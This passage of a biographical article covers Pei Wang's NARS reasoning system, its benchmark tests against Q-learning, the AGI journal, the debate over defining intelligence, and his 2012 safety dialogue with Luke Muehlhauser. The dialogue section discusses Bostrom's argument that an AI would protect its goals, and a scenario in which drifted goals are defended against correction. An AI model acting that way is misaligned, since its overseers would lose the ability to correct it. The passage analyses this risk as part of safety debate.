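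ONA is built to learn from its own actions. If a robot sees a closed door, pushes it and then sees it open, ONA forms a rule that pushing a closed door leads to an open door. It adds evidence for the rule each time the sequence recurs, and the evidence counts for less if the events were further apart in time. ONA has no way to determine how long to wait before counting a prediction as failed, so it adds a little negative evidence as soon as the rule's conditions are met. If the door then opens, the positive evidence outweighs it.

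When someone gives ONA the goal of an open door, it looks for rules that lead to an open door. It acts on the best rule if that rule is reliable enough and its conditions hold. Otherwise, it turns the conditions into new goals and works backwards from them. At first it has no rules, so it tries actions at random, and it does this less as its rules improve.

### Tests of the software

The software's most practical use has been in systems that combine it with neural networks. In 2020, in a joint project with Cisco, Hammer, Lofthouse, Wang and two colleagues published a model that combined NARS with deep learning to detect anomalies in a "smart city". *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021), by Hugo Latapie and colleagues, describes a broader Cisco framework that uses OpenNARS. They believed it was the first to apply NARS to real-time visual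 reasoning. Another group used NARS in a NASA project on warning drivers of collisions. The success of such a system does not show how much NARS contributed to it.

Comparisons with other learning programs isolate its contribution better. The usual comparison is with Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). A simple Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. Hammer found that ONA did about as well as Q-learning on simple versions of Space Invaders, Pong and a robot task, and better when the right action depended on more than the current situation.

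*NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (Beikmohammadi, 2022), a course project at Stockholm University, tested the two programs on seven harder tasks, giving each program one run of 100,000 steps per task.

| Task | Rewards given to the Q-learner | Better performer |
|---|---|---|
| Walking past a cliff | −1 per step, −100 for falling | Q-learning |
| Driving a taxi | −1 per step, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, +20 for a delivery | Q-learning |
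| Flappy Bird | +1 per step survived | Q-learning |
| Crossing a frozen lake (four versions) | +1 for reaching the goal | ONA |

ONA did best on the lake, including the two slippery versions, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and the Q-learner failed. Beikmohammadi took this as a sign that NARS copes well with chance, but the table suggests that the difference in feedback could also explain the results. ONA received a signal only when it completed a task, while the Q-learner received all the rewards. Q-learning beat ONA in the three tasks where those rewards gave it extra information and lost in the other four.

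The Q-learner's settings may also have hurt it on the ice. Its share of random moves fell with every attempt, to about 6% after 300 attempts, whether or not it had found the goal. Its learning rate stayed at 0.7, so one unlucky slip could undo much of what it had learned. Beikmohammadi acknowledged that other settings might change the result, but pointed out that ONA needed less tuning. That is an advantage for a program meant to handle unfamiliar tasks.

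Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023) developed the comparison in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*. They called NARS a promising alternative with competitive performance, particularly where chance plays a part. Neither belonged to Wang's group, but the study was not fully independent. They thanked Hammer for advice and proofreading, and received part of their funding from Digital Futures, which hosted Wang in Stockholm from September to November 2022 and again in May and June 2023.

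*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) describes a different experiment, which tested how five programs responded when a task changed. Each program had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and passed when it kept the pole up for an average of 195 steps, just under four seconds, over 100 consecutive attempts. The experimenters then reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the cart right, and restored them once the program had relearned the task.

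Every program did much worse after the controls were reversed. Eberding and colleagues report that only ONA performed about as well after the controls returned to normal as it had at first, which suggests that it kept its old skill while learning the new one. But they report that the Q-learner and a deep-learning version of it reached the passing standard faster after each change. That looks like a benefit from experience too, even if their performance fell further at each change. The evidence for ONA is thinner, because it had only five runs and most of the others had 30. The experimenters justified this by saying ONA behaves deterministically, although they describe its early exploration as semi-random.

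These tests went well beyond the dissertation's small examples, with ONA learning from its own actions over 100,000 steps. But the taxi task has only 404 situations a driver can reach, and ONA received each one as a bare number, with no facts about taxis or passengers to reason with. Hammer also switched off the component that handles general knowledge to keep his comparison fair. The results therefore support ONA as a learner of simple skills, but they do not test how well NARS would handle a large body of knowledge.

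### Return to China and recent work

Wang resumed teaching in China in 2012 with a course on AGI at Peking University. He also lectured at Reykjavik University that summer. In the draft preface to *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, he thanked his audiences for their feedback. A Shanghai publisher has since brought out two of his books in Chinese, *An Outline of Intelligence Theory* in 2022 and *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation* in 2026.

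His recent papers extend the same design to new subjects. He wrote with Bowen Xu about causal inference in 2024 and about objects and the sense of space in 2025. A 2025 paper with Kristinn Thórisson, one of the experimenters in the pole-balancing study, discusses the old division between AI that manipulates symbols and AI built from neural networks. In Wang's summary, NARS is neither. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) proposes a new account of how the logic itself should handle goals.

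Wang was still at Temple in 2026. He listed his spring office hours and announced the new Chinese book on his Temple home page, *Dr. Pei Wang*.

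## The AGI journal and the disputes over intelligence and safety

Few researchers adopted Wang's theory of intelligence, but he did a great deal to build the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2006 he helped to organise the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute's workshop in Washington, DC, where he presented a plan for developing NARS into a thinking machine. He co-chaired the programme committee of the first AGI conference, held in Memphis in March 2008, and edited the proceedings with Goertzel, his former colleague at Webmind, and Stan Franklin.

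The conference has continued since then, and Wang chaired the 2013 meeting in Beijing. In *The AGI Conference Series* (2026), the AGI Society calls the conference the oldest scientific gathering devoted entirely to general machine intelligence. Past speakers include Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, both leading figures in mainstream machine learning, so AGI research was never completely separate from that field.

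The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published its first volume in 2009 and is older than the AGI Society, which now owns it. The society's *Governance* page dates the first board of directors to September 2011, with Goertzel as chair and Wang as vice chair. Its *Leadership & Board* page lists both in the same posts and Wang as the journal's editor, so he has edited it from the start.

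The aims on the website of the AGI Society's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* reflect why AGI was founded as a separate field. The editors want work with long-term potential for building general-purpose systems, and care less about immediate applications. Authors may write about a single technique if they explain how it relates to intelligence as a whole, such as by discussing whether it would scale. The editors welcome work from every technical tradition, including neural networks and statistics. The journal is peer-reviewed and free to read, with two issues planned each year. Its fifteenth volume began in November 2025.

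### What counts as artificial intelligence

The journal's main debate was about a paper by its editor. Wang submitted *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* in March 2019, and it appeared that August. Dagmar Monett, Colin Lewis and Kristinn Thórisson then invited other researchers to comment. The resulting *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) runs to 100 pages. Having separate editors gave the debate some independence, although Thórisson had written several papers with Wang and sat on the society's board.

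Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition records how people already use a word, and on that basis AI is whatever AI researchers do. A research team uses a working definition to decide what to build. To judge working definitions, Wang borrowed four requirements that Rudolf Carnap had drawn up for the concept of probability. A good definition stays close to common usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is simple. The first requirement excludes any definition of intelligence that an ordinary person would fail or that only a human could meet.

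According to Wang, a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence. He grouped the main approaches into five types, by what each requires a machine to have in common with a person.

| Type | What the machine shares with a person | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions, as in a simulated brain | Too closely tied to human biology |
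| Behaviour | Inputs and actions, as in Turing's test | Human behaviour depends on human experience |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | Nobody can say which problems need intelligence |
| Function | Separate abilities, such as learning or planning | Abilities developed separately are hard to combine |
| Principle | The way a lifetime's experience shapes behaviour | The mind may be too messy for a neat theory |

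Wang's definition belongs to the last type. He describes the principle as a function F, with A = F(P), where P is everything a system has perceived and A is everything it has done. A machine and a person can share F and still behave quite differently because they have had different experiences.

Wang considers these types different fields that share a name for historical reasons, though many researchers regard them as different routes to the same goal. He had already argued his view in a Chinese article, *人工智能的五大派* ("The Five Schools of Artificial Intelligence"; Wang, 2015), which compared the schools to lenses of different magnification, each suited to a different question and none more correct than the others. The best design for imitating people may be a poor one for solving a particular problem, so a project has to choose its main goal.

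The four requirements are not enough to make that choice. Wang concedes that they often conflict and that researchers weigh them differently. They help identify a definition's trade-offs, but someone who cares mainly about practical results could apply them honestly and still prefer the capability type.

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone accepted Wang's definition as one among many but objected to using any narrow definition to decide what counts as AI. He also thought it failed Wang's own test of exactness, since a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "adapt" and "insufficient" mean. Any one-sentence definition needs some explanation, so the length of Wang's explanation matters less than what it leaves out. Wang says that intelligence comes in degrees and that a more intelligent system adapts more efficiently or reorganises its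 knowledge in more complicated ways, but he gives no measure of either and doubts that a fixed set of test problems could provide one.

Another objection concerned Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation, by which he means following a fixed procedure that turns each valid input into the right output. NARS follows fixed procedures only within single steps, and may handle the same question differently the next day. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, William Rapaport (2020) replied that nobody had claimed a single algorithm must do everything, and that AI programs had always used heuristics, which he defines as algorithms for finding good-enough solutions. He preferred to define AI as "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out. Rapaport is right that NARS is still a computer program and computes in the ordinary sense. Wang's contrast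 makes more sense as advice to designers, who cannot write a complete procedure for a problem they have not foreseen.

Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin (2020) gave the most interesting counterexamples, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*. A "Resilient Expert", such as the bee, has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. The bee navigates by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of its own movements. A "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but cannot buy food, copes badly with shortage. Crosby and Shevlin considered both intelligent and wanted the definition to give some weight to success at difficult tasks.

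The composer is the easier case for Wang. Nobody has a procedure for writing a great new symphony, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge, at least while composing. The expert is harder, but Wang can answer that an expert who learned these skills can still adapt, even if it rarely needs to. He cannot say this of skills that came from evolution, because he counts only adaptation within an individual's lifetime. An animal with superb inherited skills and little ability to learn would therefore have instinct but hardly any intelligence. This is consistent, but many people don't talk about animals this way, so the definition meets his first requirement somewhat less well.

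Wang published a fourteen-page response in the same issue and kept the definition. He also applied it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person. In 2019 he wrote that machines may well surpass people, perhaps inevitably, if intelligence means solving problems, but that there is no higher level to reach if it means following certain principles. In his view, a machine that follows those principles might outperform people on some problems but would remain comprehensible because its designers understood the principles.

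This is not very reassuring, because the programmers of a chess engine understand how it searches and still cannot predict its moves or beat it. If a machine could outplan its designers in politics or engineering, they would have the same difficulty, whether or not anyone called it superintelligent.

### The dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser

Wang had discussed this danger seven years earlier with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation that studied AGI safety. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) records the messages they exchanged over two weeks in April. Depending on what "AGI" meant, Wang agreed that it was likely to arrive this century, that it might threaten humanity's existence and that a good outcome would take careful effort. But he rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to speed up safety research and slow down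 capabilities research so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe.

Wang and Muehlhauser disagreed partly about how to define intelligence. Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon defined it as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, and AGI as a system that at least matches people at this in virtually every domain. Wang said that this kind of AGI would never be built. He associated it with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which does not count as intelligent on Wang's definition. Muehlhauser answered that his own definition covered both AIXI and systems like NARS, provided they were good enough at achieving their goals. He asked whether Wang thought people were close to a natural limit on that ability, but Wang did not answer. Muehlhauser had the stronger argument, because the danger he described depends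 on what a machine can do.

Wang's main argument was about goals. A system starts with original goals from its designers or users, and uses its beliefs to derive further goals that should help achieve them. Suppose a household robot has the original goal of keeping its owner healthy. It learns that walking is good for the heart, so it derives the goal of getting the owner to walk every day. Its knowledge is limited, so it may be wrong about what the owner needs. It also lacks the time to keep checking every derived goal against the original, so it might still urge the owner to walk after the owner breaks an ankle.

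In Wang's design, a derived goal can also become more influential than the goal it came from. In Wang's summary, *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) describes motivations as persistent, changing over time and restricting one another. The designer therefore cannot fix a system's later goals by choosing its first ones without also controlling all its experience. Wang did not think this was always bad, and pointed out that human civilisation was not a logical consequence of human biology either.

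Muehlhauser agreed that derived goals would change but expected an advanced system to protect its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing them.

Bostrom's argument shows that an agent would have a reason to protect its goals, but not that it would succeed. The agent would have to foresee the change and know how to prevent it, and gradual drift is hard to notice. Wang's account, however, does not rule out such protection. If a system wants its owner to be healthy and believes that it will do more for the owner's health if it keeps wanting this, it could use the usual method to derive the goal of preserving its original goal. It could do the same for a derived goal that had become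 dominant. Together, the two arguments describe a worse possibility than either does alone, in which a system's goals drift and it then defends the new ones against correction.

Wang concluded that the safety of AGI would depend mainly on education. He regarded intelligence as morally neutral, since designers could give a system any original goals, and the same system could later develop very different goals depending on its experience. People would learn to teach such systems by working with "baby AGIs", much as parents learn to bring up children. He developed the idea with Jordi Bieger and Thórisson in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015).

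The comparison with children alarmed readers who commented below the dialogue. One said that children routinely grow up to be awful people, and that a machine would lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most adults fairly predictable. Another replied that most children turn out about average, which raised the question of how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. A more hopeful reader noted that teachers could raise AGIs in a controlled virtual world, inspect their thoughts and copy those that turned out well.

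These would be real advantages, but they depend on someone building a system whose thoughts a person can read. Wang's own position also weakens the comparison with children. Children respond to praise and disapproval partly because of what they inherit, but Wang said that an AGI's body and initial motivation need not be human-like, so its designers would have to decide what made it teachable.

Wang was also sceptical of Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme of designing an AI's goals so that it reliably benefits people. He doubted that people could agree on what those goals should be. He also argued that even a system with the right goals could do harm through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation, and that no proof could exclude this, because safety is a claim about the world and proofs can only establish theorems. Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time and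 might be incoherent, but he still favoured working on it because it might be the only way to secure a good future. He thought the most promising approach was for an AI to learn human values and work out what people would want if they knew more. Since this also relies on learning, he was not sure that he and Wang disagreed about education.

Wang was right that nobody can guarantee safety, but this is also true of aircraft and medicines, and engineers still make some much safer than others. He agreed that people should do their best to make AGI safer. The remaining question was how much risk to accept while they learned how. One reader thought Wang's argument counted against him, writing that if Wang was right, he had given a reason not to spend money on safety research, but no reason to keep funding capabilities research. It seems better to postpone building a powerful system that nobody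 can make reliably safe.

Wang had told Muehlhauser that nobody had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks did as much damage as risky research. Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same about experiments to make the H5N1 bird flu virus more dangerous to people, but Wang did not address the comparison. His demand for evidence is also hard to reconcile with his theory, in which an intelligent system has to act on whatever incomplete evidence it has. By that standard, uncertainty about AGI is not enough reason to carry on. Another reader raised a better objection, doubting that anyone could cut funding in a way that stopped progress worldwide. If only the more careful laboratories slowed down, the others might build AGI first.

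They also disagreed about when safety work could begin. Wang saw no chance of making AGI safe before anyone knew how to build it. Muehlhauser replied that much of the work could start at once, such as finding out what people want. Each was partly right. Researchers now test language models for deception and try to understand their internal workings, without waiting for agreement that these models are AGI. But most of this work requires a model to study, as Wang expected, so researchers could have done little of it in 2012.

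Wang ended the exchange on 20 April, saying that further attempts to convince each other would not be an efficient use of their time. He still lists it under *Interviews* on his website. Safety and ethics was one of the four main topics of his graduate course on AGI in spring 2024.

### Language models

Wang wrote *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* for Chinese readers after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In Owl Byte's *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang* (2025), a Temple University podcast, he described an active debate about whether deep learning and language models could lead to AGI. He presented NARS as an alternative that needs neither huge datasets nor great computing power, and suggested that the two approaches could complement each other. NARS runs on modest hardware, but it has not been tried on most of the tasks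 language models perform, so it is hard to judge how much computing power it saves.

Wang's technical objection goes back to the 2019 paper, where he argued that deep learning has trouble learning in real time from data that arrive piece by piece, and that it aims at a single mapping from inputs to outputs. Crosby and Shevlin replied that researchers in deep reinforcement learning were already working on systems that would keep learning for as long as they ran, though they admitted that this goal was a long way off.

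Language models have since become much more capable, and by late 2026 they were proving famous open conjectures in mathematics and completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is clearly intelligence if intelligence is defined by capability. It is weaker evidence of intelligence under Wang's definition, because a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. But a model working as an agent can read an error message, change its plan and save notes for the next attempt, which is a limited kind of adaptation. Wang's prediction that AGI in Muehlhauser's sense would never be built looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2012, and the systems that have come closest were built largely without his principles.

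Language models also complicate a distinction Wang drew in 2019 between systems whose behaviour developers settle in advance and systems that acquire their knowledge, including moral knowledge, after they start to run. He argued that the two need different regulation. Language models learn most of what they know from data, as Wang's system would, but mainly before release, when developers can still test the result and decide not to release it. A regulator would learn less from testing the kind of machine Wang wants to build, because its goals would keep changing in use.
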